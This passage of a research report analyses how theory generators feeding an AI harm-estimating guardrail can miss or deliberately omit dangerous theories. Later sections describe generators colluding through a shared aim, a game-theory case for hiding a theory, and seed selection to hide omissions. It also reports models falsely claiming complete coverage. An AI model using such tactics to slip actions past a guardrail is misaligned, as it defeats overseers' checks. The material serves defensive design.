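Running a generator again costs far less than training a new one, and because its output involves chance, it may propose a theory that it left out the first time. A developer can widen the search by drawing many theories from one generator or by assigning regions of the theory space at random. Choosing at random which generators answer a question saves money, but it narrows the search and can miss an omission that the full set of generators would have caught.

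### Drawing many theories from one generator

If a generator proposes a theory with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, the theory appears at least once in N draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a rare theory, a 95 percent chance of appearing takes about 3 ÷ p draws.

| Chance of the theory on each draw | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
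| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Most of those draws repeat theories that the generator has already proposed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if K theories hold a share α of the generator's probability, N draws produce on average at most K + N(1 − α) different theories. A generator that puts 99.9 percent of its probability on five theories therefore yields at most six different theories, on average, in 1,000 draws.

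Repeated sampling works better when the draws are split among several generators. Suppose one of five generators proposes the cracked main once in 100 draws, and each of the others once in a million. Splitting 1,000 draws equally among the five gives an 87 percent chance that the cracked main comes up at least once, while taking all 1,000 from one of the other four gives a 0.1 percent chance.

The system also has to combine the draws properly. In the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, the generator can sample several sets of statements for one question, and the system averages the estimator's answers over the sets. Suppose the estimator accounts for a crack only when a statement mentions it, and puts the chance of a burst at 6.1 percent for sets that mention the crack and 0.1 percent for the rest. If the generator mentions the crack in one set out of ten, the expected average is 0.7 percent,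 below the guardrail's 1 percent threshold. With five sets, a single mention is enough to block the action, so the guardrail blocks it 41 percent of the time. With 100 sets, the average settles near 0.7 percent and the guardrail blocks the action only 4 percent of the time. Extra sampling therefore makes the guardrail more likely to wrongly allow the action. Giving the estimator the statements from all the sets together would avoid this.

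### Raising the temperature

Language models have a setting called *temperature* that flattens their probabilities. At temperature T, each option's probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power 1/T. The table applies a temperature of 2 to an imaginary generator that can write three sensible theories and 10,000 garbled sentences.

| Output | Normal probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
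|---|---|---|
| A: faulty gauge | 90% | 21% |
| B: customer draws water | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| C: cracked main | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| All garbled sentences together | 0.1% | 71% |

The crack is now seven times as likely, so about 420 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding it, instead of 3,000. But most of the output is nonsense, which the estimator has to reject. A real language model applies the temperature to each word or part of a word, so errors also build up over a long theory. No temperature can recover a theory that the generator gives zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Some common settings create such zeros by discarding the least likely words before each draw.

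In *SimpleStrat*, Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o 100 times to name one of the Great Lakes, at a temperature of 1.5. It named Lake Huron once and Lake Ontario never, with a strong bias towards Lake Erie. GPT-4o can surely identify Lake Ontario as a Great Lake. A hundred draws can't distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of 1 or 2 percent, but they show that a well-known answer can be missing from a fairly large sample even at a high temperature.

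### Exploring during training

GFlowNets also need randomness during training to reach the remote theories described earlier. Usually, the network takes a uniformly random step some of the time, but this may almost never produce a remote theory. Suppose a theory takes ten particular steps, each with 20 options, and the network takes a random step a tenth of the time. If it would never choose any of those steps on its own, it builds the theory about once in 10²³ attempts.

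*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) changes how the network learns from its errors. A network can lower its average training loss by correcting its probabilities or by sampling fewer of the sequences it gets wrong. Standard training prevents this avoidance by treating the sampling probabilities as fixed in each update. The new method instead raises the probability of sequences that the network samples too rarely for their score, with a stronger push for larger errors. It gives no such push to sequences that the network samples too often, since that would increase the error.

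One test of the method was a search for short protein fragments that might kill microbes, among about 6 trillion possible chains of ten amino acids. Averaged over four runs, it found 11,637 different fragments that passed a computer screen, compared with 111 for standard training and 2,674 for the two-network method of *Avoid What You Know*, though the two-network method did better in one of the runs. Nobody knows how many suitable fragments exist, so the counts show that the search was much wider, but not what share of them it found. Like the earlier methods, this one gets no signal from a region that the network never enters.

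### Measuring recovery when every theory is known

The benchmark that Chen and colleagues built measures coverage directly, because a program can list every theory that fits the data. It has three domains:

- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which factors change when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes diagrams of cause and effect that would produce those changes.
- **Block structures.** The model sees a grid from above and proposes stacks of blocks that match the view, with no block floating. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one to three blocks high, 27 structures fit.
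- **Genetic rules.** The model sees traits of two parents and their offspring, and proposes logical rules, built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that would explain the offspring's trait.

For each problem, the model usually makes as many proposals as there are theories that fit the data. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the data, and *Uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. *Recovery* is the number of distinct valid proposals divided by the number of theories that fit. Suppose 40 theories fit and a model makes 40 proposals. If 36 are valid but only 20 of those are distinct, Validity is 90 percent and Recovery is 50 percent. A test of correctness alone would not show that the model missed the other 20 theories.

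Recovery fell as the number of fitting theories grew. The table gives average Recovery at the easiest and hardest of three levels for four of the seven models tested.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 99% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% → 51% | 100% → 49% | 70% → 24% |
| GPT-4o | 61% → 7% | 59% → 14% | 38% → 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% → 2% | 19% → 6% | 29% → 11% |

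The best models did almost perfectly on the first two domains, so Chen and colleagues gave three of them larger problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered between 58 and 72 percent of 160 causal graphs, and between 65 and 79 percent of 125 block structures. Every proposal was valid, so the models missed the rest only because some proposals repeated earlier ones.

These results look less alarming when compared with random sampling. Drawing 160 times, independently and with equal probability, from 160 theories would recover only about 63 percent of them, because some draws would repeat by chance. The models could beat that figure, and reach 100 percent on small problems, because the procedure takes their earlier proposals into account. They also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well recover more. The kinds of theories the tested models missed are stronger evidence of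 a blind spot.

On the hardest genetic problems, none of the seven models recovered a rule with four or five operators, although they recovered up to 68 percent of the simpler ones. Pooling the theories from all seven would therefore have missed every complex rule. More random sampling didn't help much either. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the three models tested. Tripling the number of proposals raised Claude Opus 4's Recovery by about 2 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Extra independent draws can't reduce the expected number of theories found, so the drop must come from variation between runs or from the way earlier proposals affected later ones.

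A model's claim that it has finished is poor evidence that it has covered the possibilities. In one genetic problem with 40 fitting rules, GPT-4o claimed to have done so after finding nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found 23 and 22, and stopped because they judged that to be enough. On a problem based on real measurements from six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule that fitted all the data, but three of the other models found none.

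### Assigning regions of the theory space

*Stratified sampling* divides the possible answers into regions and searches each one separately. Chen and colleagues tried this on the genetic problems by asking for rules with a specified number of operators, one level at a time. Their published percentages correspond to 78 rules, of which 29 were complex.

| Model | Rules found before | Rules found with stratification | Complex rules among them |
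|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the seven models found more rules overall. The other three found fewer, because proposals used for complex rules were no longer available for simple ones. Even if no two models found the same complex rule, all seven together would have found only eight of the 29. The experiment also set each level's quota from the true number of rules at that level, which a real predictor wouldn't know. A pool could gain the complex rules without losing simple ones by adding the stratified draws to the ordinary ones.

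In the method of Wong and colleagues, the language model first suggests ways to divide the possible answers into regions. For US states, it suggested east or west of the Mississippi. The model then estimates how many answers lie in each region. For each draw, the system picks a region at random according to those estimates and asks for an answer inside it. With this method, GPT-4o named all five Great Lakes. On a set of hand-picked questions with many valid answers, the share of answers it found in 100 draws rose by about 20 percentage points. On a larger set built automatically from Wikidata, the gain was at most 5 points.

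Sampling by region might help a theory generator more when a rare theory is common within its region. Suppose a generator proposes the cracked main once in 1,000 draws, but once in five when asked for a fault in the pipe itself. If the system chooses at random among four regions (instruments, customers, pipes and weather), each draw has a 5 percent chance of proposing the cracked main, and 59 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding it. Fixed quotas do slightly better, since 14 draws per region, or 56 in total, give the same chance. Random choice becomes useful when there are too many regions to search every time. If the system can search only 30 of 100 regions for each question, picking them at random each time means that no region is permanently excluded. The importance weights described earlier must then include the probability of choosing the region.

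Recent models can produce useful regions for open-ended tasks. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for pools of 150 stories, slogans or uses for everyday objects. In one method, the model first named five broad directions, then used each for a fifth of the requests. These pools were more varied than pools of independent answers, at little extra cost. Adding an instruction to stand out from other likely answers gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. The main measure of variety was the average difference in meaning between answers, which can rise without adding ideas.

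The weakness of all these methods is that someone must first divide the possible explanations into regions. If the generator divides the pumping problem into instruments, customers and weather, sampling randomly among them will never produce an explanation involving the pipe. A generator could also deliberately hide thousands of theories by leaving out a single region. Developers should therefore take the regions from an outside source, such as an engineering checklist, or combine the regions listed by several generators. They should also reserve some draws for explanations that fit none of the listed regions.

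### Choosing generators at random

Suppose a developer has ten generators, and six of them always omit the cracked main while the other four would propose it. To save money, the system picks three at random for each question. Of the 120 possible trios, 20 contain only generators that omit the cracked main, so the probability that none of the three proposes it is 1/6. Running all ten always includes a generator that proposes it.

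| Generators chosen at random from the ten | Chance that all of them omit the crack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 7 or more | 0% |

Choosing a new trio for every question makes at least one failure more likely than keeping the same trio throughout. Suppose ten dangerous actions come up, and each passes only when the trio is missing the crack, which has probability 1/6. New trios let at least one action through 84 percent of the time, while a fixed trio lets all ten through with probability 1/6 and otherwise none. The expected number of failures is about 1.7 either way, but if a single failure would be a catastrophe, the fixed trio is safer. However, new trios produce pools that differ from question to question, which could alert an auditor to the omission.

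Choosing a few generators at random makes sense when their misses are accidental and mostly unrelated. If each of ten generators independently misses a theory 20 percent of the time, three of them will all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. Running all ten would take more than three times as much compute and reduce that risk by less than one percentage point. Random sampling weakens the defence when many generators share an omission, because a small sample may consist entirely of those generators. If developers suspect that related generators share omissions, they can pick one at random from each family instead of three from the whole list.

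A system could vary the number of generators with the stakes. It could begin with three, stop if they give good reason to block the action, and run the other seven before allowing anything irreversible. For less serious actions, it could run all ten on a random tenth of questions and compare the results. If an omission affected 30 questions, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of them got the full check. That check might reveal the omission, but possibly only after the system had allowed some harmful actions.

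### Listing theories from a grammar

A much simpler generator uses a *grammar*, a set of rules for building every valid statement in some language. It lists the statements in order of length or picks among them at random, and it has no learned preferences to bias it. For small problems this is better than any language model. Chen and colleagues could measure Recovery only because an ordinary program had already listed every theory that fit, including the complex genetic rules that every model missed.

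As factors are added, the number of possible theories soon becomes too large to score them all. Four factors can be linked by cause and effect, without loops, in 543 ways. Six factors allow about 3.8 million diagrams, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a million diagrams per second would finish the six-factor list in four seconds, but would need about 130,000 years for the ten-factor one. Picking diagrams at random doesn't help, because with ten factors each draw has only about a 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ chance of producing any particular diagram. The grammar can also lack the terms to describe a crack.

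Such a program could still be valuable in a pool if it covers only short theories. A list of 200 components gives 200 theories in which one component is responsible and 19,900 in which a pair is, few enough for an estimator to score them all. Learned generators would probably propose many of these anyway, and the program would do little about complicated theories that they miss by accident. But it would prevent any generator from keeping a short theory out of the pool, deliberately or not.

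### Where the random numbers should come from

A language model asked to choose at random tends to favour certain options. According to Wong and colleagues, GPT-4 assigned 87 percent probability to "California" when asked to name a US state. They compare this to how people often pick blue and seven when asked for a random colour and number. If the generator picked its own regions at random, it would probably return to the parts of the theory space it already searches too often.

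A generator that controlled its random numbers could also hide a deliberate omission more easily. Computers usually produce random-looking numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. As in the earlier example, suppose a perfect generator leaves the crack out of ten draws by chance 35 percent of the time. If it could try several seeds and submit whichever list it preferred, it could find a list without the crack 72 percent of the time with three seeds and about 99 percent of the time with ten. Rerunning the chosen seed would not expose the selection, because the submitted list would be a real random sample and the rerun would reproduce it.

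The operator should draw the seeds from a source that the generators can't influence, such as a hardware device, after finalising the generators and the question. The system should use each seed once and keep every list it produces. Each generator also needs its own seed, because two nearly identical models with the same seed could produce nearly identical lists, and the second list would add almost nothing to the pool.

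## Adding theories supplied by people

Random sampling can't produce a theory that every generator gives zero probability, but a person can write it down. Scientists, engineers and accident investigators have recorded a huge number of explanations, and developers can add these to the candidate pool whether or not any generator would have proposed them.

### Scoring every theory that scientists have proposed

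In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues suggest scoring every existing scientific theory alongside the generator's own. The system would then not overlook any theory that scientists had already proposed, and a generator couldn't exclude one by leaving it off its own list. Better theories may still be missing, but Bengio and colleagues point out that science has the same limit, because its knowledge is always provisional and extends only to the best theories so far.

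The assurance is weaker for specific questions. Engineers know that frozen ground can crack iron pipes, but nobody has published the theory that one particular main has a crack. Someone has to apply the general theory to that main, and if a generator does this, it can still leave out theory C. It would be safer to use a simple program that goes through a list of known causes of pressure loss and states each one for that main.

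The estimator can also give too little weight to a theory it receives. Bengio and colleagues expect an estimator with limited computing power to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose predictions take a lot of computation. This helps by favouring workable approximations. For a large molecule, the system would rely on chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics. But it could also favour "the gauge reads low" over a detailed account of how frost shifts the soil and bends a pipe. Engineers often have simulators for such processes, and a developer could supply the simulator along with the theory.

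### Claims that the generator has to consider

In the 2026 design, the generator must consider any claim that appears in the question's records, so the calculation must include some human theories. This rule relies on the labels that contextualization gives to records. A record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a *communication act*, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time.

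Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system records that the society made this claim in 2025. It treats the claim itself as a separate statement, and the estimator should give that statement a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

The rule connecting the two is Requirement 4.6 of the paper. Its main purpose is to train the estimator, which learns about the truth of unobserved claims only when the generator produces them. It also helps the estimator distinguish what is true from what people say.

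The rule guards against omission because the generator cannot choose whether to include a claim that appears in the question. An auditor can check compliance by comparing two lists, without judging whether a claim is plausible or why the generator left it out.

The estimator can consider a claim without believing it. Suppose an inspector reports a crack in the main, and the estimator would otherwise give a crack a probability of 10 percent. If this inspector reports cracks in half of cracked mains and 2 percent of sound ones, the probability of a crack rises to 74 percent and the estimated chance of a burst to 44 percent. If the inspector instead reports cracks in half of cracked mains and 40 percent of sound ones, the figures are only 12 and 7.4 percent.

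The rule does nothing if the question leaves out the report, so whoever selects the records for a question can still cause an omission. The operator should therefore search the archive with a program that the generators can't influence. Contextualization can also lose a claim. If the inspector wrote only that a joint "looked tired", the software has to determine whether this is a claim about a crack. A large archive may also contain too many claims, because the generator is meant to propose a small set of statements and 500 reports may contain thousands. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data to produce a particular effect, so their analysis doesn't cover someone who deletes the inspector's report.

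An operator could use the rule deliberately. If an engineer suspects a crack, the operator can add the engineer's note to the question, and the generator then has to consider the crack.

### A procedure for collecting human theories

Neither of LawZero's designs includes a procedure for collecting theories from people. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. Search the scientific literature and hazard records for explanations of similar data, and ask experts for their own.
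2. Restate each explanation precisely enough to derive predictions from it.
3. Guarantee each one a place in the candidate pool.
4. Have the estimator score it by the same rules as any other theory.

The sources in the first step have different gaps. Scientific papers cover general mechanisms but rarely a particular site. Hazard records, such as accident reports and lists of near misses, describe only what has already gone wrong. Experts can add things that nobody wrote down, such as a repair that a pipe fitter remembers from 20 years ago, but their experience also limits what they imagine. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites research in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one.

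A person's theory has to be restated precisely because the estimator can't calculate a likelihood for "the pipe is in bad shape". An engineer who means that the pipe is cracked has to say how large the pressure drops should be and on which nights they should occur. The person who proposed the theory should then check that the restatement hasn't changed its meaning.

The guaranteed place protects a theory from any filter that discards unpromising candidates before they reach the estimator. It also requires a small change to importance sampling, which uses the probability that each source proposes a theory. That probability is unknown for a person, so the system can instead treat the human list as a source that produces each of its theories exactly once, which adds 1 to the denominator of the theory's importance weight.

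In the earlier example of 100 draws that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing theory C, the harm estimate was usually 0.1 percent but occasionally about 55 percent. If a person also supplies C, C's denominator is 1 + 0.01, and the human copy gets a weight of 0.99, close to the correct total of 1. The estimate is then about 6 percent in 99 runs out of 100 and about 11 percent in the other, so for this theory one human contribution helps more than thousands of extra draws would.

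In the last step, the system gives theories from people no bonus for their origin, because a bonus would let anyone push a favourite theory. It should also ignore how confident the experts are. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

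### How clumsy wording can hide a good theory

The prior in the 2025 design halves with every extra bit of length, so a theory can lose weight because of how someone wrote it. Suppose an engineer describes theory C in a form that is three bits longer than necessary, which is less than the length of a typical English word. Those three bits divide C's relative weight by eight, from 1 to 0.125. C's posterior weight falls from 10 percent to 1.4 percent, and the estimated chance of a burst falls to 0.92 percent, which is low enough for the action to pass a 1 percent threshold.

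A prior that favors short theories is especially likely to penalize human theories for their wording, because engineers write for other engineers and add qualifications, while a generator trained on the prior learns to write briefly in the system's own language. The system should therefore look for the shortest equivalent version of each human theory and calculate the prior from that. Several translators could search for it independently, and the engineer could confirm that the shortest version they find keeps the original meaning.

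A theory should have a lower prior when its extra length comes from added detail. If an engineer says that the crack is in one particular metre of a main about a kilometre long, specifying the location takes about ten bits, so the prior should be about a thousand times lower than for a crack anywhere in the main. But the system should also add the general version, "the main has a crack", because the engineer may be right about the crack and wrong about the place. The two versions overlap, so the sum over theories must not count the specific one twice.

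The 2026 design should be less sensitive to wording, because a coherent estimator gives paraphrases the same answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend paraphrasing or translating statements to test whether the real estimator's answers stay the same.

### What happens to the other theories when a new one arrives

The ordinary version of Bayes' rule has no step for adding a theory. If theories A and B share all the probability, a new theory C starts at zero, and no amount of data can raise it. One solution is to include a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is correct. It holds some probability in reserve, and a new theory takes its prior from there.

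The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn used this idea to build an extension of Bayes' rule called *open-minded Bayesianism*. When someone proposes a new theory, the reasoner gives it a prior as if it had been there from the start, calculates its likelihood on the existing data, and rescales the old theories' probabilities without changing the ratios between them.

In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant, and all five test positive for salmonella. The inspector assumes that a dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. Even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives is only about 3 in 10,000, so the inspector suspects that the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. With equal priors, this new theory is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, although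 no new data have arrived.

The next table applies the method to the pumping station. It reserves 10 percent of the prior for unproposed theories and assumes they give the data a likelihood of 0.2. Someone then proposes theory C.

| Theory | Prior before C | Posterior before C | Prior after C | Posterior after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty gauge | 67.5% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 57.2% |
| B: customer draws water | 22.5% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 28.6% |
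| C: cracked main | none | none | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Unproposed theories | 10% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

A is still twice as probable as B, and C's prior comes entirely from the reserve. The example also shows how unreliable the reserve's numbers are. With C on the list, we can see that the original reserve should have had an average likelihood of 0.335 instead of 0.2. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid such guesses by leaving the reserve's prior and likelihood unspecified, so their method gives only comparisons between the listed theories, such as A being twice as probable as B.

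A guardrail needs a probability of harm, so it needs values for these numbers. Before anyone proposes C, the reserve has 9 percent of the posterior weight, and the estimated chance of a burst could be from 0.1 to 9.1 percent, depending on how dangerous the unproposed theories are. The guardrail blocks the action if the unproposed theories give a burst a probability above about 10 percent. Without a reserve, the estimate would be 0.1 percent, with no allowance for unproposed theories, but a large reserve combined with a pessimistic guess about their danger would make the guardrail block nearly every action.

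Physicists have tried putting explicit numbers on such reserves. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) examines how strongly people should believe a theory that predicts partner particles for the known ones. Several of the observations that seem to support the theory have no other known explanation. By default, the paper gives unknown explanations the same prior as a new hypothesis with no support, then doubles that prior to represent an imaginary pessimist. Comparing the two results shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. If the pumping station's reserve doubles to 20 percent, the guardrail blocks the action when the probability of a burst under the unproposed theories is above about 5 percent, instead of 10.

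Accepting new theories also creates a risk of *overfitting*, where someone tailors a theory to the existing data. Suppose the records show whether the pressure dropped on each of 20 nights. A theory that treats each night as a coin toss gives the recorded sequence a probability of about one in a million. A theory that lists the 20 results gives it a probability of 1, although it explains nothing. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an endless stream of such theories can stop Wenmackers and Romeijn's method from ever settling on the true one.

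The paper's remedy is to give a new theory no credit for fitting old data. The theory is assigned the same likelihood on those data as the existing pool, so it can gain weight only by predicting new observations. In the original three-theory example, C would start with its prior share of 4.8 percent instead of 10 percent, and the estimated chance of a burst would be about 3 percent, which is still high enough for the guardrail to block the action. In other cases, the delay in giving a new theory more weight could be dangerous, because the old data may be the only evidence available before someone has to decide.

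The length-based prior offers a different protection. A theory that lists the results of 20 nights needs about 20 extra bits to do so, which divides its prior by about a million and cancels the advantage it gains from the list. This is a good reason to correct clumsy wording in human theories but still apply the length penalty to them.

### Why people should contribute before they see the AI's list

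People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this using *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into branches. One group of students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

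Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "other". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, which together accounted for another 39 percent. Students who saw this tree should have assigned about 47 percent to "other", but they assigned only about 16 percent. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could see, just as the calculation for the pumping station spreads C's share over A and B when C is missing.

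A second study produced the same result and also found that seeing a shorter tree led people to think starting failures were less common overall. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

Later experiments looked for the cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or simply trust the list. Failing to think of the causes had the broadest effect, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes added to it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

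A person who reviews an AI's list of A and B may therefore conclude that it is nearly complete. The evidence for this is indirect, because most of these experiments asked people to assign percentages, not to propose theories. But causes that don't come to mind when someone estimates "other" probably won't come to mind when someone looks for causes to add either.

It is safer to ask people for theories first, giving them only the data and locking in their answers before they see anyone else's. Seeing the AI's list first could matter even if it influences people only modestly. Suppose ten engineers each independently have a 20 percent chance of thinking of the cracked main. All ten would miss it 11 percent of the time. If reading the AI's list first lowers each engineer's chance to 10 percent, all ten would miss it 35 percent of the time.

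People can still review the AI's list afterwards, as long as they can only add theories, not delete them. Some of the generators' proposals may remind them of other theories. The first round should also avoid categories that an AI chose, because the AI could have left one out.

### Whether AI already influences what people propose

Locking in answers doesn't help if the engineers consulted a chatbot before they arrived. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much AI help makes people's ideas alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI help as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other.

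*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) reports the opposite effect. More than 800 people suggested new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied collection of ideas than those who saw none. The results might differ because the story writers used the AI's idea as a starting point, while the people in this study saw several examples and had to add something new. Neither task has a right answer, so it is unclear which result applies to explaining data.

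Spiro, who found the similar errors in three AI models described above, also looked for signs that AI had influenced human forecasters. The study used 179 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts from before and after the launch with the answers the models later gave.

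The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, but it was also moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.36). If the models' answer was 50 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about one extra point towards it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.4 to 3.7 points. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site publishes a median, which would hide the influence on a minority. The result suggests AI hadn't taken over expert forecasting by then, but a modest influence remains possible, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

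Spiro also found signs of influence in the opposite direction. Across five topics, the errors people made before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. A correlation across five topics is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, people who have never used AI can still share the models' blind spots.

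Human contributors are therefore most valuable when they know something missing from the models' training data. The pipe fitter's memory of an old repair adds more to the pool than a tenth expert's general knowledge of pipes. Hazard records from before 2022 are also useful because chatbots can't have influenced them, although the models may have trained on them.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

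Even a pool with every theory that people have ever proposed could lack the true one. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they know, but this method works only if the true theory is among the theories they have considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those alternatives about as well. If he is right, today's scientists have probably missed some too.

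One of Stanford's main cases is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that each part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive cells, which carry its features to the next generation. The facts of family resemblance were available to everyone, but according to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

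Critics reply that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments and more ways to share ideas, so they should miss fewer alternatives than Darwin's generation did. Stanford has answered that modern science may be more conservative, because peer review and competition for grants discourage unusual theories. If so, published papers would be a poor source of the theories that a theory pool most needs.

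The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty makes a different objection, that an unknown alternative may keep the parts of the current theory that make it successful. Nineteenth-century engineers had no theory of relativity, but it would not have changed how they designed bridges. This objection is strong for a guardrail, because a missing theory changes the harm estimate only if it implies a different probability of harm. The objection is weaker when the AI system proposes something new, such as releasing an unfamiliar chemical, because current theories have rarely been tested on such actions.

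Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger add that a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives is itself evidence that few exist. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a serious alternative exists. If the searchers would find it 90 percent of the time, their failure to find one lowers that chance to 9 percent. If they share a blind spot and would find it only 30 percent of the time, their failure lowers the chance to 41 percent.

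Stanford's argument applies best to fundamental theories about things nobody can inspect directly. The possible causes of low pressure in a water main are much better known, and an engineer can dig up the pipe and look. A list of theories supplied by people may be nearly complete for a pumping station but miss the theory that matters in a new area of biology.

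## When related generators leave out the same theory on purpose

In new fields, where people have few theories to offer, the candidate pool depends mostly on its generators. A second generator is a useful backup only if it proposes a theory that the first leaves out, and it might not for three reasons. The two may share a blind spot that makes the theory hard to find. They may have inherited the same aim, such as getting actions past the guardrail, which leaving out the theory serves. Or they may communicate and agree to leave it out. Omissions caused by a shared aim or an agreement are *collusion*, while those caused by a blind spot are honest misses.

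Generators that share an aim can collude without exchanging messages. Suppose the developer described earlier, who kept the version of a generator with the fewest blocked actions, makes ten copies of it and runs them on separate machines, with different random seeds and no access to each other's lists. All ten will still tend to leave out the cracked main, because they have the same habits and the same data. Isolating the generators keeps them from making agreements but can't remove an aim they already had.

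The test suggested earlier, which varies whether an action depends on the answer, could help separate the causes if researchers also varied whether the generators can communicate. The table shows how each cause should affect theory C, the cracked main.

| Cause of the omission | No action at stake, no contact | Action at stake, no contact | Action at stake, contact allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Missing | Missing | Missing |
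| Shared aim | Proposed | Missing | Missing |
| Agreement | Proposed | Proposed | Missing |

Real results would be less clear-cut, and a generator that recognises a test may behave differently. Selection can also turn an aim into a fixed habit, so the ten copies might omit cracks even when nothing is at stake. The test would then wrongly suggest a blind spot. To catch this, researchers would have to check whether the missing theories are mostly alarming or mostly hard.

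### Omission as a game

Under the union rule, a theory stays out of the pool only if every generator omits it. Suppose a generator's training has left it acting as if it earned 10 points when C stays hidden and 1 point for proposing C. The points are shorthand for how strongly training favoured each result, and the generator need not calculate anything. Nine other generators each omit C independently with probability p. If this generator omits C too, its expected gain is

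10 × p⁹

When p is 0.9, hiding C earns 3.9 points on average, compared with 1 point for proposing it. When p is 0.7, hiding C earns only 0.4 points on average, so proposing it is better. The two choices are equal when p is about 0.77.

A larger pool makes hiding C less attractive. With one other generator, hiding C is worthwhile if the other omits it more than 10 percent of the time. With 99 others, hiding C is worthwhile only if each omits it more than about 97.7 percent of the time.

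The game has two stable outcomes, because each generator's best choice depends on what the others do. If all ten generators propose C, none can gain by omitting it, because the others will still supply it. If all ten omit C, each earns 10 points, and a generator that proposed it alone would earn only 1. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone takes part.

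One generator with no stake in the outcome can change that choice. Suppose eight of the nine others omit C with probability 0.9, but the ninth has no stake and misses C only by accident, 20 percent of the time. If the first generator omits C, it stays hidden with probability 0.2 × 0.9⁸, or about 8.6 percent. Hiding C is then worth 0.86 points, so proposing it becomes the better choice.

All these figures are for generators that choose independently, but copies of one model will nearly always make the same choice. If one copy omits C, the others almost certainly do too, so hiding is worth almost the full 10 points. The next table divides ten generators into equal families. Members of a family always make the same choice, and each family omits C with probability 0.7, independently of the other families.

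| Families among the ten generators | Chance that all the other families omit C | Expected gain from hiding C |
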